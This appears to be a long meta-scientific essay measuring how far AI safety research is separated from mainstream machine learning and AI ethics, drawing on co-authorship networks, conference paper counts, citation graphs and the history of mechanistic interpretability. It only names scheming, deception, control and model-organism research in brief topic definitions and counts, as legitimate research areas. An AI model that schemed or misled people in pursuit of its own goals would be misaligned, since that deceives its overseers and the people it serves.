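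The overlap is uncertain because one annotator assigned the categories, and a second might have assigned them differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh may also have underestimated the overlap by excluding "sociotechnical safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research. They considered it a natural candidate for linking the fields but left it out because its meaning was unclear.

### Are the subjects converging?

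Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used SentenceBERT, which, like the SPECTER model in Kirchner and colleagues' inventory, turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers. For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of the list when treated as a vector. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each year, they averaged this over every possible pair of one safety paper and one ethics paper. They also compared each year's safety papers with the average of the whole ethics corpus, and each year's ethics papers with the average of the whole safety corpus.

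The similarity rises over time, mainly because safety papers move towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read this as a possible convergence in meaning, but caution that some of the recent increase may come from AI writing tools, which can make scientific prose more uniform. The tools probably can't explain the whole pattern, since we would expect them to pull ethics papers towards the safety average as well. They also can't explain changes from before they were in common use.

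A change in the sources is a more serious worry. The 383 papers from the earlier review end in November 2023, so every safety paper from 2024 onwards comes from the list of organisations and individuals. That list includes several groups that work largely on policy, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Suppose a typical governance paper has a similarity of 0.5 to the ethics average and a typical technical paper 0.2. If governance grows from 10% to 30% of the safety papers, the average similarity rises from 0.23 to 0.29 without either kind of paper changing. The ethics papers come from the same two conferences throughout, which could also explain why most of the movement is on the safety side. Repeating the comparison with only the technical papers, or with the same organisations in every year, would test this explanation.

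The measure also compares only the centres of the two literatures. If every vector has a length of 1, the average similarity over all pairs equals *ā* · *b̄*, the dot product of the two fields' average vectors. The same rise could result from a slight shift in every safety paper or a large shift in a few, so the measure can't show whether any particular safety paper has become closer to any particular ethics paper.

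### Separate authors and similar subjects

Two groups can become more alike in what they study while continuing to write separately. Once chatbots were in wide use, both fields had reason to study them and could do so independently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who coexist without much contact may reinvent each other's ideas without citing the originals. That would make their texts more similar but leave their co-authorship network unchanged.

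The two studies also differ in what they can detect. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, so their homophily figure of 83.1% does not show whether the divide was shrinking, growing or stable. They have the data to calculate homophily for each year, but the number of papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and the larger networks of later years would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also left out preprints and company reports, which make up much of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety corpus, so some of the papers responsible for the apparent convergence may be missing from the co-authorship study.

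Both teams have released their data, so someone could combine the two approaches by taking the papers on a shared problem, such as unreliable benchmarks, and checking whether safety and ethics authors cite each other. If they do, the two groups are exchanging ideas without co-authoring papers. If they don't, the similarities in their texts probably come from parallel work.

Both studies compare safety with ethics, and neither measures the distance between safety and mainstream ML. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had no corpus of ordinary ML papers. Many of the terms they found distinctive of safety papers, such as "reinforcement learning" and "self-supervised", are common in ML generally, which suggests that safety papers might look quite close to mainstream ones on the same measure. But their corpus includes papers from Google Research and Meta, so this may be weak evidence about researchers at safety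 nonprofits.

The 95,887 papers that Roytburg and Miller filtered out, 94% of the total, could help fill this gap, because the conference records list their authors. For each of the 4,564 authors in the network, someone could count the discarded papers they wrote and their co-authors on those papers. If most of the safety authors had many mainstream co-authors, their distance from ethics would look like the ordinary separation between two specialties. If they had few, that would be the first direct evidence from these conferences that safety researchers are also separate from mainstream ML.

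## Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

The AI Safety Research Tracker counts safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and its results appear in the post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Its team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety, and about nine in ten of these date from 2024 or later.

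| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The published figures don't yet include NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Even without it, 2026 has more safety papers than all of 2025. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS should change the count more than the percentage. If NeurIPS has about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them concern safety, 2026 will have around 1,440 safety papers in total.

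The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026. The conferences grew more than fourfold over the same period, so safety's share of papers grew 25-fold. The 2026 figures are much more certain than these growth rates, which depend on the nine papers from 2019. If the model wrongly classified one in every 500 papers on other subjects as safety papers, about five of those nine would be mistakes, but only about 22 of the 999 in 2026. Measured from 2020, the share grew only about twelvefold.

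The share of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ETO's earlier estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research covers a much larger literature and uses a broader definition, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

### A second count with similar results

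Silva and Oduro found almost the same rise in November 2026. They examined 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 from the same three conferences, plus the general AI conference AAAI, three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The biggest jump was again between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

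The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their data and methods are so similar. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two studies include the same number of papers from those conferences. Both used DeepSeek models, gave them only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into nearly identical classes. If DeepSeek models tend to classify any abstract that mentions harmful outputs as safety research, both counts are too high.

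Silva and Oduro used a model to classify the papers in two stages. It first screened every paper, keeping doubtful ones. It then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers and rated whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. They dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182. To test the labels, they had a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both stages on a sample.

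They report the agreement between the models as Cohen's κ, which has the same form as Newman's r:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a very high κ of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on the decision about side notes, but κ was only 0.46. Most papers pass the side-note test whichever model applies it, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

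One of the researchers also judged all 131 cases in which the models disagreed on an important label, and sided with DeepSeek in 96. But on the initial screen, the researcher sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 DeepSeek had kept a paper it should have dropped. This kind of check can't catch mistakes that both models made. The tracker's team reports no error rate in its post, but it has published the prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check them.

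The definition of safety affects how papers are classified more than the choice of model does. Silva and Oduro's corpus includes 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Silva and Oduro's model agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It classified 31% of the papers they had labeled as safety under reliability and 32% under general ML. Many of the researchers counted as safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network may therefore be mainstream ML researchers who work on robustness, which is another reason not to treat that network as representative of the safety community.

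### Who writes the papers

The tracker's team also searched the full texts of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to at least one of these groups, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (16%) in 2026. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804 and account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers.

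The 2019 share is not a reliable starting point because that year had only nine papers, and two fewer linked papers would have made the share 33%. Of the roughly 600 linked papers, about 450 appeared before 2026. They made up a third of the 1,350 papers from those years, so the 2026 share was around half the average for the previous seven years. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

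*How much of ML research is about AI safety* ranks organisations by lead organisation and by any affiliation. MATS comes first in the ranking by lead organisation with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. The leaders by any affiliation include Google DeepMind with 107, OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. The ranking by lead organisation favours nonprofits because a company got credit only if its own staff led the work, while a training programme could get credit for a paper that only thanked it, and Mila sometimes got credit for papers its members had only co-authored or mentored.

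Google DeepMind was a partner rather than the leader on 65 of its 107 papers, or 61%. *What holds AI safety together*, written by Columbia students, concludes that the company laboratories are insular, and this figure is some evidence against that. But the tracker includes only papers that passed conference review, so it leaves out the reports that laboratories write in-house and post on their own websites. Those reports probably have fewer outside authors.

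Some of the 150 linked papers may also come from people who have little to do with the safety community, because most of the research at listed organisations such as Mila and Google is ordinary ML. Mila (2026) announced over 90 papers at this year's NeurIPS, about twice the number of safety papers it led at all three conferences since 2019. Google (2026) had over 130 papers at ICML across Google Research and Google DeepMind.

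Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. A grant from one of these funders to a university group that otherwise does mainstream ML would also connect the two communities, in a way that a co-authorship network would miss.

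### New interest or a new label?

The tracker's team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Mainstream ML researchers may have taken up safety problems, but the "safety" label may also have spread to ordinary work on language models. Companies that sell chatbots have to train them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and papers about this training can easily count as alignment research.

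The area labels in a list of ICML 2026 papers hosted by Hugging Face fit loosely. The "safety" area includes a paper on a method for provoking hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and another on detecting AI-generated images. A paper on training models to satisfy conflicting human preferences is in the area for large language models, even though "AI Safety" is one of its keywords. The tracker's classifier doesn't rely on these areas. It has a separate class for truthfulness and reliability, where the hallucination paper would probably belong.

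The classifier also applied the same instructions to every year, so the growth can't be due to conference organisers changing their categories, but it could be partly due to authors changing their vocabulary. Suppose a group published a method in 2021 for making a text generator less offensive, and an improved version in 2025. If the 2025 abstract mentioned aligning the model and preventing misuse, the classifier might count only the 2025 paper as safety, although the research had hardly changed.

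Silva and Oduro's ratings are the best available evidence on whether passing mentions of safety account for the growth. In every year, the share of papers rated as about safety was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the second stage than after the first. Since the final share was 0.5% in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, roughly a quarter of the candidates must have passed the second stage in 2020 and about four-fifths in 2025. Papers that mention safety only in passing therefore don't explain the growth. But the two models agreed less on this rating than on any other label, after correcting for chance, and the rating can't distinguish authors who care about safety from authors who mention it in the first sentence for other reasons.

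*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former quantitative trader who is new to the field, takes a more cynical view. After building a database of nearly 4,000 papers, the writer thought that most of them were not substantive, and that academics had written them to earn citations and good jobs rather than to make catastrophe less likely. This is only an impression. Even if it's right, it would be evidence that the separation is shrinking, because ambitious academics have little reason to write safety papers unless hiring committees and reviewers respect the subject.

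To build the database, the writer started with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety papers. The other 5,000 or so cited several safety papers without clearly being about safety themselves, which hints that some safety work is cited outside the field. But some of the original 350 may be papers on training methods that everyone in ML cites, so we can't conclude that the rest of the safety literature is as widely known.

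Both explanations for the growth are probably partly true. Someone could estimate how much each contributes by checking what the researchers who wrote the 804 unlinked papers were publishing before 2023. Those who worked on image recognition then and study deceptive models now have moved into safety. If they were already fine-tuning language models, the main change may be in how they describe their work.

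### Which safety topics reach the conferences

Each study also gave every safety paper one main topic. The table lists the larger topics and some of the smallest.

| Topic | What it covers | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people want | 457 | 398 |
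| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as hacking | 55 | 11 |
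| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of bad behaviour | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people in pursuit of their own goals | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how goal-directed systems behave | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 | 3 |
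| Biorisk | Preventing help with biological weapons | 3 | 1 |

The six largest topics make up 89% of the tracker's safety papers. They suit ML conferences because they already resembled mainstream ML research. Researchers can study them with openly available models and report the results as benchmark scores. Control and model organisms, two topics closely associated with the safety community, together account for 14 of the 2,328 papers.

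These figures probably undercount accepted papers on the smaller topics. A paper that trains a misbehaving model to test an interpretability method may be counted under interpretability instead of model organisms, and monitoring overlaps heavily with control. Control and model organisms became established topics only around 2023, so researchers have had few chances to submit papers on them.

The tracker covers only accepted papers, so we can't tell whether researchers submit few papers on these topics or reviewers reject them. ICLR publishes rejected submissions, so we could check this there. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 27.4% of submissions this year, and a much lower rate for papers on control would suggest that reviewers are part of the explanation.

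The studies disagree about which topics were largest in the early years. The tracker's team found that adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% by 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models grew. The results probably differ because Silva and Oduro counted robustness as safety only for language models and AI agents, and most robustness research in 2020 was about image classifiers. The disagreement also involves very few papers, since Silva and Oduro counted only 34 safety papers in 2020, 19 of them on interpretability or monitoring.

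### Methods, venues and whose harms count

Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. About 38% of safety papers analyse a model's internal workings, but only 1.1% include a study of people and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. These methods look much more like those of mainstream ML than those of AI ethics, but Silva and Oduro didn't code the methods of general ML papers, so they couldn't measure how close the resemblance is.

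They also report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at ML and language-processing conferences and only 63 at the three ethics conferences, which they say safety research "barely enters". This is misleading without a baseline, because the ethics conferences published only 1,708 papers, 2.5% of the corpus. Safety papers made up 3.7% of the papers there and 3.1% elsewhere, so safety researchers haven't avoided the ethics conferences any more than other researchers have. We might still have expected a higher share, since these conferences exist to discuss the harm that AI can do.

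Silva and Oduro mainly argue that the dominant definition of AI safety treats some harms as catastrophes but harm to Black people as mere "bias". They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought similarly treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the abstract, and none names a Black community. Of the 254 papers in the corpus that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

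They acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, because their instructions assigned most papers on social bias to the ethics class. Their count of safety papers that mention race has the same problem, although they present it as a way around it. The instructions had already removed many of the papers most likely to mention race. The evidence on language is stronger. Several papers found that filters for toxic text, or alignment training itself, worked badly for speakers of African American English, and even these papers called this an ethics problem rather than a safety problem.

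Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at these conferences are about topics related to catastrophe (control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk). About 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Most of the safety papers are about how models behave and contain little about who would suffer if the models failed.

### Sharing a conference without sharing colleagues

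A safety paper and an optimisation paper at the same conference may share no authors, readers or reviewers. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, far more than anyone could read. NeurIPS takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris this year, so two attendees may be on different continents.

A paper at an ML conference may also criticize the safety community's work. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML 2026 for *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (SODA Lab, *Paper Alert*, 2026). They argue that censors can also use methods for preventing harmful output. The award suggests that mainstream researchers are interested in alignment, but it doesn't show that they approve of the safety community's work.

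Safety researchers could publish at ICLR for years and be reviewed mostly by one another, so peer review may be weak evidence of contact with the rest of the field, even though reviewers have to read the papers. Conferences try to match papers with experts, which makes two interpretability papers much more likely to share a reviewer than an interpretability paper and one on optimisation. Even if each paper had five reviewers picked at random from the 18,054 that ICLR used in 2026, two papers would share a reviewer in only about one case in 700.

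Under the conflict-of-interest rules in its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) bars people from reviewing the work of anyone with whom they have written a research article in the past three years. It also hides submissions from reviewers who have recently shared an employer with an author. In a small topic where most people have worked together, these rules could force organisers to find reviewers outside the group. Reviewing may therefore create contact between people whom a co-authorship network shows as unconnected. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens because the conferences keep reviewers' assignments confidential.

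## Interpretability research as a test case

In interpretability research, a difference in subject matter is less likely to explain why a safety paper doesn't cite a mainstream one. Since about 2021, academics in natural language processing (NLP) and a separate group, many of whom came to the subject through AI safety, have studied the same kind of language model with many of the same methods. The second group calls its work "mechanistic" interpretability. Interpretability is also the largest safety topic at the main ML conferences, so a split there would affect a large part of safety research.

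### Two groups studying the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the academic line of interpretability research back to about 2016, when NLP researchers began publishing studies of what neural networks learn about language. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main NLP society. ACL's annual conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

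Mechanistic interpretability began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in a series of online articles in 2020. Most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. Olah later recalled that a senior colleague at Google had dismissed all interpretability research because of them, and that he had wanted a name that would make such sceptics reconsider. He aimed to work out which algorithms a network's weights implement.

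This approach was new in computer vision. But when Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, academics had been doing similar work for about five years. They had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find out what information a model's internal activity contains, studied which words a model attends to, and looked for individual neurons that respond to particular concepts. Mechanistic researchers took up all of these questions and added findings of their own. When they discovered "induction heads", for example, they explained how pairs of components work together to continue a repeated pattern, whereas earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time.

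Many of the people who joined the mechanistic group came from outside NLP, and some from outside ML. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because understanding models better might also help people build more dangerous ones. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many academics didn't know the group existed.

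### Complaints about missing citations

In 2023, as mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that these papers ignored earlier work. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others important, but regretted that it did not engage with about five years of research on the same topics.

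Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of an overlooked precedent is activation patching, a way to find which parts of a model cause a particular answer. A researcher runs the model once on a normal input and once on a corrupted input that makes it answer wrongly. She then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activity of one component with its activity from the normal run. If the model now answers correctly, that component probably helps produce the right answer.

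In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one of them published at BlackboxNLP. The milestones of mechanistic interpretability listed in *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also include two 2020 studies that used such causal methods.

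The example is weaker evidence of separation than it appears. Belinkov was one of the four authors of the 2022 paper, so Nanda had credited academic NLP but cited the wrong paper. The mistake was also in an online guide, which would not be included in a count of citations between papers. The mistake may still have mattered, because newcomers learn the field from such guides. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them could easily miss a paper from 2020.

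Ideas also moved from the forums to academia. In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist posted the "logit lens", which shows what word a model would predict if its calculation stopped partway through. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit the post and report that researchers quickly adopted the method.

Saphra and Wiegreffe provide testimony and examples rather than a count of citations. They sort papers by the lead authors' background and networks, calling a paper mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and academic if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability community. This makes sense for a history, but a citation count would need a stricter rule, because knowing whom an author cites may influence how a researcher classifies that author.

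The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote also come from one side. They don't report how often academics failed to cite relevant forum posts, although academics who had never heard of the mechanistic group can't have cited it much. Both work in academic NLP interpretability, and Transformer also interviewed Saphra about the safety community's insularity, so their account and Transformer's aren't independent. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same account, but they take it from Saphra and Wiegreffe.

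It is also unclear how far the complaints apply to mainstream ML, which itself paid little attention to NLP at the time. In an earlier analysis of ICML 2020 papers, Saphra found that over three times as many referred to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as to any ACL conference. CVPR wasn't much larger. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) count 1,461 papers at CVPR in 2020 and 1,263 at ACL. A mechanistic researcher who ignored the NLP literature may therefore have been behaving like a typical ML researcher. The missing citations are evidence of a gap between mechanistic researchers and academic NLP, but much weaker evidence of a gap between safety and ML as a whole.

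### What a citation graph of NLP shows

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured who cites interpretability research in NLP. They started with all 9,248 papers published at two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, and added every paper that cites or is cited by one of them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

For the conference papers, they used each paper's submission track and treated the "interpretability and analysis" track as interpretability research. This broad category includes studies of models' limitations and robustness as well as their internal workings. For papers from elsewhere, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract, choosing among eleven tracks and "other". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.61 out of 1.

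On 556 papers that two of the researchers had read and labelled, every paper the classifier labelled as interpretability was correctly labelled (a precision of 1.0), but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers (a recall of 0.42). Together with its overall accuracy of 87.8%, these figures imply that it missed 68 of about 117 interpretability papers.

Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to interpretability papers came from other kinds of paper. Their classifier's low recall probably inflates this result, although they argue that it makes their estimates conservative. Suppose 40 of every 100 citations to interpretability papers come from other interpretability papers. A classifier that recognises only 42% of the citing interpretability papers would count about 17 citations as internal and 83 as external, when only 60 are external.

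They also repeated the count using only conference papers with known tracks. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers and 62.9% from outside. Interpretability papers make up only about 7% of the papers with known tracks, so they supply more than five times their proportional share of these citations. That isn't unusual for a specialty. By the classifier's labels, interpretability was roughly in the middle of the tracks for the share of citations that came from within. The share of references that went to interpretability papers ranged from 11.2% in the large language models track to 1.3% in sentiment analysis, which studies the opinions and emotions expressed in text.

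These results show that academic interpretability is well connected to the rest of NLP, but not how well it is connected to the mechanistic group, because Mosbach and colleagues have no label for that group. They would count both a mechanistic paper at ACL and an academic one as interpretability, so a citation between the two would appear as a citation within interpretability.

Adding a label wouldn't be enough, because of how they built the graph. It includes a mechanistic paper from elsewhere only if that paper cites, or is cited by, an ACL or EMNLP paper. The graph therefore leaves out mechanistic papers with no such citations, which would be the strongest evidence of separation. It also leaves out citations between two papers from elsewhere. If a mechanistic paper in the graph cites one ACL paper and 40 online articles by Anthropic, only the ACL citation appears.

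Someone could adapt the method by collecting papers from both groups without using citations to select them, for example from BlackboxNLP, the mechanistic workshops, Anthropic's online articles and the Alignment Forum. They would label the lead authors by where they first published on interpretability, before looking at any reference lists, and put joint papers in a separate category. They could then use the full reference lists to count citations in each direction, including only works that existed when the citing paper came out. There seems to be no published count of this kind.

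A survey by Mosbach and colleagues provides limited evidence of what NLP researchers were reading. In spring 2024, they asked 138 members of the NLP community which interpretability papers had influenced their work. Of the 29 papers that more than one person named, about five concerned mechanistic interpretability. Some of these may be by academics who had adopted the term.

### Have the groups moved closer?

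According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, academics were increasingly describing their own work as mechanistic by 2024, partly because the term attracted students and funding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote a year later that academia had not broadly adopted it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures, based on having a language model judge whether interpretability papers from several conferences claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

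| Conference | Interpretability papers that claim to be mainly mechanistic |
|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 7.9% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17.7% |
| ICML 2024 | 17.3% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23.4% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30.1% |
| ACL 2025 | 26.8% |
| CVPR 2025 | 7.7% |

By 2025 the label was about as common at ACL as at ICLR, which supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's account. The ACL figure is imprecise, though, because the percentages Moshkovitz and colleagues give for ACL suggest a base of 56 papers, so 26.8% would be only 15. They also checked just 25 of the model's answers, across all its questions, and agreed with 22. The figures measure how authors describe their papers, not which community the authors come from.

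BlackboxNLP has also changed, and ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. The workshop received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote one of the few it selected for a talk, which presented a tool for finding circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. The workshop also ran a competition on finding circuits and related structures, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports only three teams in one track and one in the other.

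Meanwhile, mechanistic researchers have started their own workshop series at ML conferences. Saphra was a panellist at the first, alongside Atticus Geiger, the lead author of one of the overlooked papers from 2020, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind (ICML, 2024). Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the second, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, and describe a third for ICML 2026. The two groups are clearly in contact, but they still have separate workshop series on much the same subject, one at NLP conferences and the other at ML conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already noted that mechanistic researchers preferred ML venues and that ACL struggled to attract them.

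Some researchers now write together across the old boundary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from organisations including Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv University. One of them, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv, is a good example of a bridge author because she also helped to organise the 2024 mechanistic workshop and co-wrote Mosbach and colleagues' study of NLP. But a paper with this many authors could make the groups look much more integrated in a co-authorship network than they are.

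Safety researchers also discuss older methods more openly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, covers probes and other methods from the wider NLP community and suggests that they may sometimes replace mechanistic analysis. But we would expect a review to cover such methods, so this isn't evidence of how often ordinary mechanistic papers cite them.

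### Would any newcomer have missed the same work?

People who enter a fast-growing field often overlook older research, whatever community they come from, and mechanistic interpretability has grown fast. Khanbayov and Kurban searched papers at five large AI conferences for topic keywords and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Their keywords probably miss many papers, but if output nearly quadruples in a year, many of the authors must be new to the topic.

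A general preference for recent work is a less convincing explanation. Mosbach and colleagues cite a study that found most references in NLP papers are to work from the previous five years, but the overlooked papers on activation patching were only two years old when Nanda wrote his guide in 2022. The reading lists in popular guides seem a more likely cause. They could have left the same gaps in the knowledge of someone who learned interpretability from those guides but had no interest in AI safety.

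To test this, someone could compare safety researchers who were new to language-model interpretability with computer vision researchers who were equally new to it. The papers would need to use the same technique and appear in the same year. They would also need to come from similar venues, because people may cite less thoroughly in forum posts, whatever their background. Researchers with a background in NLP would provide a third group.

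Suppose that, among papers using activation patching, 70% of those by NLP researchers cite the work from 2020, compared with 30% of those by newcomers from vision and 25% of those by newcomers from safety. The gap between NLP and safety would be 45 percentage points, but the gap between NLP and vision would be 40, so being new to the subject would explain most of the difference. If 65% of the papers by newcomers from vision cited the earlier work instead, their rate would be 40 points higher than that of newcomers from safety, which would suggest that the safety community was cut off from that literature. The comparison should use the first public version of each paper, since reviewers often ask authors to add missing references.

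## What network measures can and cannot show about a cultural gap

A safety researcher who doesn't cite a relevant paper from mainstream ML may not know it exists or may not trust it, and her reference list looks the same either way. People who talk about a cultural gap usually mean something like distrust, so we need to say what the gap consists of before asking whether a network could reveal it.

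We can define a cultural gap between two groups of researchers as a difference in whom they trust, what they accept as evidence, which problems they think matter, and where they seek recognition. The groups may differ on one of these and agree on the rest.

### What each difference would look like in the records

Trust should affect who writes with whom. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. The Alignment Forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment for a living. If safety researchers choose co-authors this way, they will write repeatedly with the same people and seldom with outsiders. But so will colleagues at any company, because they share an office and access to the same models. Living in the same city has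 a similar effect. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings. To isolate the effect of trust, we would have to compare safety researchers with other ML researchers at the same company or in the same city.

Differences in standards of evidence are harder to detect from citations. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie argues that mainstream researchers demonstrate a system's capabilities and report its average performance, while alignment researchers must show what it will not do, even in the worst case. If both groups followed these standards, safety papers might rarely cite benchmark results. But a difference in subject could have the same effect, because researchers who study rare failures have little use for average scores even if they trust them.

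The standards may also differ less in practice than in principle. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that only four included worst-case or adversarial results and none included an independent check of the main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no mainstream papers for comparison. But nearly all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined relied on automated metrics, which are also standard in mainstream ML.

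Researchers who disagree about which problems matter should choose different topics, and so cite different papers and publish in different venues. Funding can produce the same pattern, because some researchers may choose a topic that a grant will pay for. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on "transformative AI" between January 2024 and December 2025. Other researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they lack the computing power to study it. Abstracts don't reveal much about motives either. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts named no harm.

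Researchers who want recognition from academics have reason to publish at academic conferences, while those who care more about other safety researchers' opinions might be content with a forum post. Expecting human-level AI soon could also keep someone away from conferences. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect it within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Conferences also matter less than they did for recognition within ML. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, said people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

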